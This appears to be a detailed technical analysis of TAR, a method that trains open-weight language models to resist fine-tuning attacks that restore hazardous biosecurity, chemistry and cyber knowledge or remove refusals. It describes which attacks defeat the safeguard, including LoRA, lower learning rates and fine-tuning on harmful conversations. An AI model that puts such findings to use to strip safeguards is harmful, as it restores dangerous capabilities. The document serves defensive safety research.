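The simulated attackers cover a narrow range. They all use the same optimiser and batch size, and one of two learning rates that differ by a factor of 2. None uses low-rank adaptation. MLAC's attacker was more adaptive in one respect, because its outer loop also adjusted the attacker's learning rate to make the attack stronger. TAR's simulated attackers keep the same settings throughout, so training doesn't show the model how an attacker might respond to the defence. If the finished model withstands other kinds of fine-tuning, it is because the protection generalises beyond the simulated attacks.

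### Why 64 steps

Whether the protection generalises to longer attacks matters just as much. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, about an eighth of the 500 that Tamirisa and colleagues consider a reasonable budget for a real attacker. In the convex example, protection against a 64-step attack would help little against a 500-step one.

MLAC had given some reason to hope that training against short attacks would protect against longer ones. Henderson and colleagues varied the length of the inner loop and found that 16 steps were enough to bring attackers' performance close to that of a randomly initialised model, even when the attackers could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps.

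Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar experiment for biosecurity. They trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on hazardous text that had not been used in training. In every case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before it fell. With longer simulated attacks, this plateau was higher and lasted longer. The defender can therefore get more resistance by using more computing power, at least up to 64 steps and against this type of attack. The experiment does not show where the gains would stop, and the researchers chose 64 steps to balance protection against the computing power required.

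Short inner loops suit meta-learning researchers who use MAML, because they usually want a model that learns in as few steps as possible. A defender has the opposite incentive and wants the model to resist fine-tuning for as many steps as possible.

### Settings and cost

For each of the three fields, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps using the ScheduleFree AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They set the weight of the retain loss to 1 throughout, and the weight of the tamper-resistance loss to 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemistry. A higher tamper-resistance weight gives more protection but reduces general ability more. The refusal experiment used a shorter run and a much smaller tamper-resistance weight.

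With one simulated attack per outer step, the inner loop takes 750 × 64 = 48,000 fine-tuning steps, as many as 96 attacks of 500 steps each. At 64 examples per step, the simulated attackers process about 3.1 million passages, counting repeats. The defender also has to compute about 12,000 tamper-resistance gradients, 16 per outer step, and the gradients of the retain loss. The inner loop would take 408,000 steps if each of the 16 attack lengths had a separate run instead of sharing one.

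The defender does this training once for each safeguard, but every attacker can start from the same released weights and use a small fraction of the compute. TAR can still be worthwhile if it forces each attacker to use much more compute than they otherwise would, or makes the attack fail.

The researchers trained on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model, its gradients and the optimiser's records are too large for each processor to hold in full, so the researchers split all three across the eight. They needed two further measures to save memory.

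The AdamW optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight, which would take 64 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at 4 bytes per number. Each simulated attack needs a fresh set, because a real attacker starts without any, but the outer loop must keep its own averages between outer steps. Before each attack, the defender therefore moves the outer loop's averages to the computer's main memory to make room for the attacker's.

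The other measure is to compute the gradient at each chosen point of the attack immediately, add it to the running total g_TR and discard the intermediate results of the model's calculation before the attack continues. Software has to keep those results until it has computed the gradient. With a small model, a programmer can average the losses from all the chosen points and take a single gradient at the end, but this means keeping the intermediate results for all the points at once. Both methods give the same update, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. Each processor can add up its own share of the gradient, so the running total requires no extra communication between processors.

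Even with these savings, Tamirisa and colleagues list computing cost among the method's limitations and say that larger models would need further optimisation.

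## Why the defender maximises the attacked model's uncertainty

The tamper-resistance loss defines what counts as a failed attack. An attacker fine-tunes the model to lower its cross-entropy on hazardous text, so one option is to use the negative of that cross-entropy as the tamper-resistance loss, which trains the model to keep the cross-entropy as high as possible after an attack. Henderson and colleagues used this loss in MLAC, and it worked on BERT-tiny. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training could diverge instead of settling. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps of a simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low.

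### Why raising the attacker's loss goes wrong

Training can diverge because the cross-entropy loss on a token, −ln p, grows without bound as p, the probability of the correct token, approaches 0.

The gradient doesn't fade either. A language model first computes a score for every token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, a similar defence for image models, give the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit:

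predicted probability − target

The target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. In ordinary training the predictions approach the targets, so the gradient shrinks and the model stabilises. When a defender raises the loss, the predictions move away from the targets and the gradient grows. When Deng and colleagues used cross-entropy in this way, the loss sometimes jumped or became "not a number", the value software returns when a calculation has no valid result. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar collapse in ordinary unlearning, where raising the loss on the text to be forgotten quickly reduces the model's usefulness to zero and makes it write gibberish.

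Averaging may explain why the attacker's loss explodes in the first few steps. The defender averages the tamper-resistance loss over 16 points along each simulated attack. Suppose the attacker's loss is 2 at all of them. If the defender raises it to 162 at the first point and leaves the others unchanged, the average becomes 12. By this measure the defence has improved sixfold, but an attacker who continues past the first few steps still gets a loss of 2.

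A model can also have a high loss and still retain the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Henderson and colleagues noticed this with their two-way classifier. If a model puts 99% of the probability on the wrong answer every time, its loss is 4.6, but anyone who swaps the two answers gets an almost perfect classifier. They therefore applied the best simple linear correction to the model's outputs before measuring the loss, and this blocked attackers slightly better on average. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so no single swap would restore the right answers, but its errors could still be ones that a few steps of fine-tuning would correct.

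### Entropy as the alternative

For hazardous knowledge, TAR therefore trains the attacked model to be uncertain. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction that gives probability pᵢ to token i:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ · ln pᵢ

The entropy of a next-token prediction is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest, at ln V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary have the same probability, 1/V. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76. TAR's tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the entropy, averaged over the positions in the hazardous text, so for Llama-3 it cannot go below −11.76.

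A vocabulary of four tokens shows how entropy differs from cross-entropy. In this example the first token is the correct one.

| Prediction | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.999997, 0.000001, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.00004 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.000001, 0.999997, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.00004 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

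Maximising cross-entropy strongly favours the confidently wrong prediction over the uniform one, because the wrong prediction's loss is ten times higher. If the defender maximises entropy instead, the uniform prediction scores best, and the confidently wrong one scores as badly as the confidently right one. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning, that lowering the correct token's probability does not guarantee higher entropy. In the example, that probability moves to another token.

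Entropy addresses both problems with cross-entropy. Its gradient falls to zero as the prediction becomes uniform, so training can converge. No point along the attack can add more than 11.76 to the sum, so a huge value at the first step can't make up for low values later. The average approaches 11.76 only if the attacked model is almost completely uncertain at every point the defender measures.

According to Tamirisa and colleagues, it was new to give the outer loop a different loss from the attacker's. Deng and colleagues had already done this for image classifiers, in work that the TAR paper describes as concurrent. One of their losses penalises the distance between the model's prediction and a uniform one. Its gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so it also vanishes when the prediction is uniform. They trained over 200 times with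 this loss and another they had designed, and saw no instability. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed maximising next-token entropy for ordinary unlearning, without simulated attacks. TAR's advance was to combine an entropy loss with simulated attacks in a large language model.

High entropy is only a proxy for safety, because a model can spread its probability almost evenly across the options and still favour the correct one. If it gave the correct option a probability of 0.26 and the other three 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the entropy would be 1.3859, barely below the maximum of 1.3863. A multiple-choice test that takes the most likely option would still mark the answer correct. Researchers therefore have to measure forget accuracy after an attack, even when the entropy is close to its maximum.

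### Why uniform predictions are not enough

A model that gives uniform predictions can still learn. In the four-token example, the gradient for the correct token's logit is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. With Llama-3's vocabulary, it is about −0.99999, close to the maximum magnitude of 1. Fine-tuning therefore starts with a strong signal towards the correct token.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the Max Entropy baseline, which maximises the model's entropy on hazardous text without simulating attacks. It lowered forget accuracy in biosecurity to 33.2%, but test attacks raised that accuracy to an average of 65.8%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in hundreds of small experiments with other methods. Almost every method raised the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, but retraining typically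 reversed the increase immediately.

The durability therefore has to come from when TAR measures entropy, which is after the simulated attacker has begun fine-tuning the weights. TAR measures it at points throughout the attack, so the released weights score well only if the model stays uncertain the whole time. A model whose predictions start out uniform but recover by step 20 would score badly at most of these points. This gives the defender a reason to change the starting weights, even though the model already looks safe before the attack.

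It is less clear what this training changes inside the model. Sondej and colleagues write that nobody had proposed a mechanism, and they suggest one. Ordinary unlearning may only deactivate the harmful parts of a network. Gradients then no longer reach them, so further unlearning leaves them in place. A simulated attack reactivates these parts, which lets the defender's gradient reach them and continue erasing them. This hypothesis is unconfirmed but plausible, and it would explain why the defender has to compute the gradient on the attacked weights.

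### How the two losses compare in practice

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps with each loss and recorded what happened during the simulated attacks. They capped the cross-entropy, so entropy wasn't being compared with an unlimited loss. With cross-entropy, the attacker's loss rose only at the start of each attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. With entropy, the attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the attack. Mazeika noted in his talk that the outer loop was also more stable with entropy. The researchers describe their goal as flattening the attacker's loss at a high value, instead of only raising its starting value.

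The cap prevents one very large early value from dominating the average, yet the attacker still recovered, so averaging can't be the whole explanation for the failure of cross-entropy. Another possible reason is that, under a capped cross-entropy loss, a confident mistake is as good for the defender as a uniform prediction, and a few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to correct the mistake.

To compare TAR with earlier methods, the researchers adapted MLAC and SOPHON to language models and called the results MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. AR stands for autoregressive, meaning that the model predicts text one token at a time. The table gives their biosecurity scores.

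| Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy before attack | Average forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

MLAC-AR's loss is the negative of the attacker's cross-entropy. An uncapped version diverged under many settings, so the researchers capped the loss at 11.76, the cross-entropy of a uniform prediction. In biosecurity, the capped version still had lower retain accuracy than TAR, and attackers recovered much more of the hazardous knowledge. It resisted attacks better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where forget accuracy after attack averaged 33.6% and 35.1%. However, its retain accuracy in those fields was only 47.8% and 36.0%, compared with 68.2% for the undefended model. These results suggest that cross-entropy can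 give some protection but greatly reduces the model's general ability.

SOPHON-AR has the lowest forget accuracy after attack, but its retain accuracy is 27.2%, only about 2 points above guessing. The model has lost almost all of its general knowledge as well as its knowledge of biology. Like the model overwritten with noise, it stays harmless because it is useless. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't get a usable model from this method despite heavy tuning.

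The result is little evidence of how well SOPHON works in its original setting. Deng and colleagues tested an image classifier that kept 96.2% accuracy on its original task. When attackers fine-tuned it to recognise ten other kinds of object, it reached only 10% to 15% accuracy after 20 passes through the data, compared with 62.7% for a model trained from scratch. Attackers using two other optimisers reached 76% and 79% after another 30 passes, so the protection was not permanent, but it was still much better than the results for SOPHON-AR would suggest.

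SOPHON-AR also leaves out the part of SOPHON that most resembles TAR, the loss that pushes predictions towards a uniform distribution. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted only SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy loss, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient fades as p approaches 0, which helps training settle, but minimising it, like maximising cross-entropy, rewards confident mistakes. Because they did not adapt the uniform loss, it is unclear whether it would have worked as well as TAR's entropy loss.

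Independent evidence on the choice of loss is mixed. Sondej and colleagues compared losses within their method, MUDMAN, which also simulates an attacker. Negative entropy gave the strongest results on WMDP's biology questions, but negative cross-entropy worked best for making models forget how to write Python code. Their models had between 14 million and about 1 billion parameters, much smaller than Llama-3-8B. MUDMAN also rescales the defender's gradient to a constant size, which probably makes divergence less of a problem.

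How they scored the two tasks may matter too. They judged the removal of Python by the model's loss after retraining, which a cross-entropy defender tries to raise, but judged biology by accuracy. Maximising entropy therefore seems better for withholding hazardous knowledge as WMDP measures it, but may not be better for every skill a defender wants to remove.

### The loss plateau

The entropy loss visibly affects attacks on the finished model. Tamirisa and colleagues ran a 1,000-step biosecurity attack with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and recorded both the attacker's loss and the entropy of the model's predictions. The entropy stayed close to its maximum of 11.76 for roughly the first 200 steps, about three times as long as any simulated attack. The attacker's loss stopped falling after step 200 and never went below 7. This long stretch of high, flat loss is called the loss plateau.

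A loss of 7 corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁷ for the correct token, or about 1 in 1,100. That is over 100 times better than a uniform guess among 128,256 tokens, so the attacker had taught the model something, but the probability is still far too low for the model to write sensible text about biology. The same attack overcame LLMU, the unlearning baseline, in fewer than 20 steps.

The near-maximal entropy is good evidence that the plateau results from TAR's training objective. The attacker was minimising cross-entropy, which does not reward uniform predictions, but the predictions stayed nearly uniform long after the 64 steps covered by training. The plateau's length is less certain, because this was a single attack at one of the two learning rates the defender had trained against, and repeated attacks gave consistent results only for the first 500 steps.

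A plateau of 1,000 steps also doesn't prove that the attacker is permanently stuck. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat resistance to fine-tuning as slower learning, because high-loss minima that gradient descent can't escape are rare and very hard to find. A high loss doesn't show whether the model still stores the knowledge, either.

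When TAR was trained against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer attacks gave a higher and longer plateau. All four versions were trained for high entropy, so the choice of loss can't explain the difference. They differed in how far into an attack the defender trained the model to be uncertain. The Max Entropy baseline fits the same pattern as a case with zero steps of simulated attack, though its other training settings also differed.

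## Durability of the biosecurity, chemical and cyber safeguards

A model can have a high loss during an attack and still be able to answer questions from the restricted field afterward. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on those questions, called forget accuracy, after each of 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 each on the chemistry and cybersecurity models. In all three fields, TAR kept average forget accuracy much closer to random guessing than earlier methods did. In biosecurity, however, several attacks restored most of the accuracy that the safeguard had suppressed.

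### The text for each field

For biosecurity, the defender trained on the cell-biology passages from the first stage and on 54,258 biology texts of about 188 words each from the Camel AI dataset.

The text reserved for test attacks comes from Li and colleagues' collection of the research papers behind WMDP's biosecurity questions. Its 598,933 pieces are closer to the questions than anything the defender trained on, so they should be especially useful to an attacker.

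Because the chemistry text is private, outsiders can't check how closely it matches the WMDP questions or repeat the experiment exactly. Li and colleagues had used their chemistry questions only for measurement, not unlearning, because they were unsure whether the safety benefit of unlearning would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

The roughly 18,000 cybersecurity write-ups come from CTFtime, a website where competitors explain how they solved security puzzles. WMDP's cybersecurity questions cover a wider range, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in, so the write-ups probably match them only partly.

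The researchers could not find a held-out dataset of similar quality for chemistry or cybersecurity, so all the hazardous text in those test attacks comes from the same source as the defender's training text. Only the biosecurity tests show how the safeguards hold up when an attacker uses text from a different source.

### The test attacks

Each test attack ran for 500 steps. The researchers ran each attack three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples, and averaged the scores.

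They varied these features:

- the text, which could be hazardous, ordinary or a sequence of both
- the optimiser
- the learning rate, and whether it changed during the attack
- the batch size
- whether the attacker updated every weight or used low-rank adaptation (LoRA)

The 26 biosecurity attacks are a broad set by the standards of earlier work, but many of them are similar. They form 13 pairs, and the attacks in a pair usually differ only in learning rate. Twenty of the 26 use the same cell-biology text. Almost every attack changes only one feature of a standard attack, so none combines, for example, held-out text with LoRA, although a real attacker could combine whatever works.

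Tamirisa and colleagues also developed TAR with many of the test attacks in view. They chose many of these attacks during early experiments and added others after finding that they broke a working version of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but an attack that nobody had thought of could do better than those in the suite.

### Average results

The table gives TAR's forget accuracy in each field. The last column shows what share of the accuracy gap between the undefended model and guessing remains after an attack.

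| Field | No safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 78% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 91% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 83% |

The share is the undefended score minus the score after attack, divided by the undefended score minus 25, the score expected from guessing. For biosecurity, this is (70.5 − 35.2) / (70.5 − 25), or 78%. The share would be 100% if the attacked model could only guess, and zero if it did as well as the undefended model.

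In chemistry, the model scored 1.3 points lower on the restricted questions after the average attack than it did at release. That difference is too small to mean much with only 408 questions.

The researchers compared TAR with four methods that train on hazardous text but do not simulate attacks: the activation-scrambling method RMU, the Max Entropy baseline, LLMU and Min Posterior. LLMU raises the model's loss on hazardous text. Min Posterior lowers the probability of the correct next token in that text until it falls below that of a uniform guess. All four also train on ordinary text to preserve general ability. Each cell below gives forget accuracy before and after attack, with the remaining share of the gap in brackets.

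| Method | Biosecurity | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 31.2% → 64.9% (12%) | 27.5% → 46.0% (8%) | 29.5% → 42.2% (20%) |
| LLMU | 29.9% → 61.3% (20%) | 30.1% → 44.3% (15%) | 27.6% → 41.3% (24%) |
| Max Entropy | 33.2% → 65.8% (10%) | 50.0% → 45.7% (9%) | 28.7% → 41.7% (22%) |
| Min Posterior | 50.4% → 66.0% (10%) | 49.5% → 47.5% (1%) | 41.8% → 41.9% (21%) |

TAR's advantage is large in every field. In biosecurity, TAR keeps 78% of the gap, compared with 12% for RMU. None of the four methods that don't simulate attacks, including RMU, keeps more than 24% in any field. MLAC-AR, an adapted older method that does simulate attacks, keeps about 44% in biosecurity. The tradeoff is that TAR has lower retain accuracy than any of those four methods.

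In the biosecurity comparison, RMU had the advantage of training on the hazardous papers that TAR never saw, yet it still lost almost all of its effect under attack. Better training text therefore does not seem to make up for the lack of simulated attacks.

Some figures in the table don't measure durability, because the safeguard had little or no effect before any attack. In chemistry, the Max Entropy and Min Posterior models both scored higher than the undefended model before they were attacked. Min Posterior also barely lowered the cybersecurity score, so its 21% there reflects a small initial reduction that the attacks happened not to change.

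These failures serve as a rough control. The researchers list the same score for the undefended model before and after attack, so they apparently did not attack it, which makes it hard to tell how much a fine-tuning attack damages a model without safeguards. The two failed chemistry safeguards suggest that the damage is modest on average, since forget accuracy fell by 4.3 points with Max Entropy and by 2 with Min Posterior. Such damage probably explains some of the remaining gap for every method, including TAR. It could account for most of RMU's 8% in chemistry, but only a small part of TAR's 91%.

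### Fine-tuning on ordinary text

Some of the attacks used no hazardous text. In all three fields, these attacks fine-tuned the model on the same ordinary biology-related passages, which the defender wanted the model to keep handling well. After one such attack, RMU's forget accuracy rose from 29.5% to 41% in cybersecurity and from 27.5% to 50% in chemistry.

Passages about biology are very unlikely to have taught the model how to hack computers, so the cybersecurity knowledge must have been in the RMU model's weights all along. Almost any further training seems to have made it available again. Someone who fine-tunes an RMU model for a harmless purpose may therefore remove its safeguard by accident.

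The TAR model did much better. After the same attacks, it scored 24% in biosecurity, 24% and 31% in chemistry, and 30% and 31% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity result was the weakest because ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by about 7 points from 23.6% at release, although it left most of the safeguard in place.

### Why chemistry and cybersecurity are less telling

TAR keeps its largest share of the gap in chemistry and its second largest in cybersecurity. The undefended model had much less knowledge of both fields to begin with, so these shares don't establish that TAR protects them best.

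If the undefended model either knew an answer or guessed blindly among the four options, its scores imply that it knew the answers to about 61% of the biosecurity questions, but only 30% in chemistry and 29% in cybersecurity. Keeping a model ignorant of material it barely knew is probably easier, so success in chemistry and cybersecurity is little evidence that the safeguards would hold in a model that knows those fields well.

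Newer models score higher on the same 408 chemistry questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores from 64.6% to 76.5% for four of them. A safeguard for one of these models would have to close a gap of 40 to 52 points, about twice the 23 points that TAR had to close for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TAR experiments don't show whether the method would still keep 91% of this larger gap closed.

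A smaller gap also makes the percentages noisier. The same report gives a 95% margin of error of 4 to 5 points for these chemistry scores. An error of 4 points would change the remaining share by 18 percentage points in chemistry, compared with 9 in biosecurity. Averaging over 24 attacks with three runs each removes some of this noise but not all of it, because every run uses the same 408 questions. Cybersecurity scores are more precise because they use almost five times as many questions, but the gap there is just as small.

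Some of the chemistry attacks were also poor tests. One lowered the score of the Max Entropy model, which had no working safeguard, from 50% to 23%, and another lowered the Min Posterior model's score from 49.5% to 22%. Both attacks evidently destroyed knowledge that had been freely available. TAR's score of 23% after the same attacks could therefore be due to the attacks as easily as to the defence. A competent attacker would notice the damage and change the settings.

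The lack of held-out text adds to these problems. The biosecurity result is therefore the best single test of TAR, even though its average is the least impressive of the three.

### What the average hides

An attacker can keep the best of several attempts, so the highest score across attacks matters at least as much as the mean. Tamirisa and colleagues published the score for every attack as a whole number, apparently rounded down. The next table groups the biosecurity attacks by their distinguishing feature and gives the range of forget accuracy within each group.

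| Feature of the attack | TAR | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack on cell-biology text | 25% | 57–65% |
| Ordinary text only | 24% | 60–68% |
| Held-out hazardous text | 24% | 70–71% |
| Two phases, with ordinary and hazardous text | 28–30% | 54–66% |
| Different batch size | 24–28% | 55–65% |
| Gradual increase in learning rate at the start | 25% | 60–62% |
| Different optimiser | 24–44% | 58–70% |
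| Learning rate that repeatedly falls and resets | 52–53% | 64–65% |
| Lower learning rate | 60–61% | 66–67% |
| LoRA | 62–68% | 69–70% |

After 18 of the 26 attacks, TAR's forget accuracy is below 31%, with an average of about 26%. After the other eight, it is between 43% and 68%, with an average of about 56%. The overall average of 35.2% is not close to the result of any single attack because it combines near-complete successes with serious failures. It would have been different if the researchers had included more attacks of either kind.

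The most successful attack on TAR's biosecurity safeguard used LoRA and reached 68%, which leaves only about 5% of the gap. RMU's worst result was 71%, so by this worst-case measure TAR is hardly better than RMU.

TAR still has a clear lead by this measure in the other two fields. Its highest score is 38% in chemistry, compared with 51% for RMU, and 36% in cybersecurity, compared with 46%. About 40% of the gap in chemistry and a little under half in cybersecurity remains after the best attack. LoRA produced or matched the highest score in all three fields, so its success was not specific to the biosecurity dataset.

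An attacker who picked three of the 26 biosecurity attacks at random would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of the eight that worked. A knowledgeable attacker would do better, because LoRA is a standard choice for people with limited hardware and lowering the learning rate is an obvious thing to try when training goes badly.

The researchers acknowledge that TAR's resistance varies against LoRA and against learning rates not included in training. They nevertheless write that forget accuracy stays near chance for nearly all attacks. That description is fair for chemistry, where 20 of 24 attacks end below 31%, but too generous for biosecurity, where fewer than 70% do.

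TAR seems to generalise well to new fine-tuning text but poorly to some new ways of updating the model. Changing the text never raised its biosecurity score above 31%, even when the attacker used the papers behind the test questions. Those papers were effective attack material, since they restored RMU's score to 70% and 71%. The attacks that defeated TAR all changed how the weights were updated, which the simulated attacks had hardly varied.

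One possible explanation is that TAR surrounds the released weights with a region of high loss that ordinary-sized updates run into but smaller or more restricted updates avoid. This would fit the success of LoRA and lower learning rates, as well as the researchers' observation that a failed attack tends to leave the model with poor general ability. But it does not explain why the lower learning rate that worked in biosecurity reached no more than 30% in chemistry and 26% in cybersecurity. The smaller amount of knowledge in those fields may be part of the reason. The researchers did not test the explanation directly in these experiments.

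### Patching one weakness

Tamirisa and colleagues argue that future work could easily fix TAR's remaining weaknesses, because they had already fixed its vulnerability to the two-phase attacks that broke earlier versions. To measure the effect of this fix, they compared biosecurity models trained with and without a simulated two-phase attack.

| Simulated attacks in training | Average after all 26 attacks | Average after the two-phase attacks |
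|---|---|---|
| Without the two-phase attack | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| With the two-phase attack | 35.2% | 29.7% |

The patch lowered forget accuracy after two-phase attacks by 29 points, from a level at which the safeguard had mostly failed to close to random guessing. It worked even though the test attacks were much longer than the one used in training.

More surprisingly, training against this one new attack also gave the model some protection against attacks it had not seen. Only two of the 26 test attacks have two phases, so a 29-point drop on those two would lower the average success rate by 2.2 points. The average actually fell by 9.7 points, so the other 24 attacks must have become less successful by about 8 points on average. Defenders would need such broader protection for patching to keep up with attackers.

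It is unclear how much the test attack differed from the one used in training, because the researchers describe it inconsistently. In their description of the patching experiment, both attacks start with ordinary text and then switch to hazardous text, but elsewhere they say the test attack reverses this order. If the order was reversed, the patch generalised further than the researchers claim, but if it was the same, the test attack was a longer version of the training attack.

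The experiment gives some reason for optimism about patching, because it shows that a defender who knows about an attack can sometimes train the model to resist it without making the model more vulnerable on average. LoRA and lower learning rates are well known, so a defender could add them to the simulated attacks.

The remaining weaknesses may not be easy to patch. The successful patch dealt with a change in text, and TAR already generalises well to such changes, but the remaining weaknesses concern how the attack updates the weights. At a lower learning rate, a simulated attack of 64 steps would move the weights only a short distance, so the defender might learn little about where 500 such steps would lead. The defender might have to simulate much longer attacks, which would take much more compute. The paper also does not report how the patch changed retain accuracy, so it is unclear whether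 a defender could add many patches without making the model less useful.

Patching also has to happen before the defender releases the weights. After that, an attacker can keep trying new attacks indefinitely and needs only one to work, so the defender has to anticipate every practical attack.

The dependence on known attacks is therefore the more serious of the two lessons. The patching result suggests that a wider set of simulated attacks would produce a stronger model, which is a good reason to keep developing the method. But the version that Tamirisa and colleagues tested still failed against LoRA, which was already a common way to fine-tune language models when they trained it. A developer releasing that version could not have relied on its biosecurity safeguard to withstand an attacker who tried a few standard methods.

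## Durability of the refusal safeguard

TAR is much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping hazardous knowledge from returning. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's existing refusal training and then fine-tuned the model on harmful conversations. After this fine-tuning, the model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% without TAR. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the TAR model complied more than twice as often as the original.

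### A different attack and a different loss

The training loop stays the same, but the simulated attacks use different text and the defender measures their success differently. The defender wants the attacked model to keep favouring refusals over harmful answers. Maximizing entropy wouldn't achieve this, because a model with near-uniform predictions can't write a coherent refusal.

The text comes from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which each conversation has two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The simulated attacker fine-tunes on the rejected answers. The defender scores the attacked model on pairs of a harmful answer and a refusal, drawn from a modified version of the dataset's test portion. HH-RLHF covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so people may have rejected some answers only for being unhelpful. Unless the researchers filtered these out, some of the text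 used in the simulated attacks was fairly mild.

The tamper-resistance loss is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), computed on the attacked weights θ′:

L_TR(θ′) = −E [ ln σ( β · ( ln[ π_θ′(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] − ln[ π_θ′(y_h|x) / π_ref(y_h|x) ] ) ) ]

- x is a harmful request, y_r is a refusal and y_h is a harmful answer.
- π_θ′(y|x) is the probability that the attacked model gives to the whole answer y after the request x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
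- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, which here is the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from the reference model.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over the pairs.

The first logarithm inside the brackets is positive if the attacked model gives the refusal a higher probability than the reference model does. The second makes the same comparison for the harmful answer. The loss is therefore low when the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful answer than it was under the reference model, and high when it has become less likely.

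Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −20 to a refusal and −60 to a harmful answer, and β is 0.1, a common choice. The table shows the loss for three possible results of an attack, where z is the input to σ.

| Result of the attack | Refusal | Harmful answer | z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | −20 | −60 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Refusals lose ground | −35 | −45 | −3 | 3.05 |
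| Refusals gain ground | −18 | −78 | 2 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, the refusal's log-probability falls by 15 and the harmful answer's rises by 15, so z = 0.1 × (−15 − 15) = −3. The refusal is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the harmful answer, but the loss is high. DPO therefore penalises an attack that weakens refusals even if it has not reversed the model's preference.

This loss avoids the divergence that Tamirisa and colleagues saw when they maximised cross-entropy, because it can't fall below zero and its gradient shrinks as the model's preference for refusals grows. But, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't directly train the model to keep the attacker's loss high, so there may be no loss plateau like the one in biosecurity. An attacker may be able to fit the harmful training text well, and the defence then depends on the model still refusing other requests.

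### Settings

The refusal training ran for 100 outer steps, compared with 750 for the hazardous-knowledge training, and used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. The tamper-resistance loss had a weight of 0.1 instead of 3 or 4, while the retain loss kept its weight of 1. The retain loss used text from Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and answers generated by language models.

The simulated attacks had the same length and batch size as before, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The biosecurity training used a narrower range that left out the lowest rate, and the resulting model failed against attacks at that rate.

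DPO normally needs a second copy of the model in memory as the reference. Since neither the reference model nor the dataset changes, the researchers saved that memory by computing all the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training.

After the 100 outer steps, the researchers fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on Magpie-Align, without simulated attacks, to restore some of its general ability. The model they tested had therefore already undergone some ordinary fine-tuning.

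During training, the researchers tracked the win rate, the share of pairs in which the refusal beat the harmful answer. It rose steadily, and by the end of training it stayed close to 100% throughout the simulated attacks, so TAR had almost fully achieved its training objective.

### The test attacks

For the test attacks, the researchers used Toxic-DPO v0.2, a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. TAR training had not used any of these conversations. Each of the five attacks fine-tuned all the model's weights in ten passes through the set, using the AdamW optimiser.

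| Attack | Learning rate | Batch size | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradual increase in learning rate over 10 steps) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 170 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 170 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 340 |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 170 |
| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | 170 |

These attacks are milder than the 500-step attacks on hazardous knowledge. Ten passes through 541 conversations total 5,410 examples, while a standard biosecurity test attack processed 32,000. The total is only about a third more than the 4,096 examples in one simulated attack.

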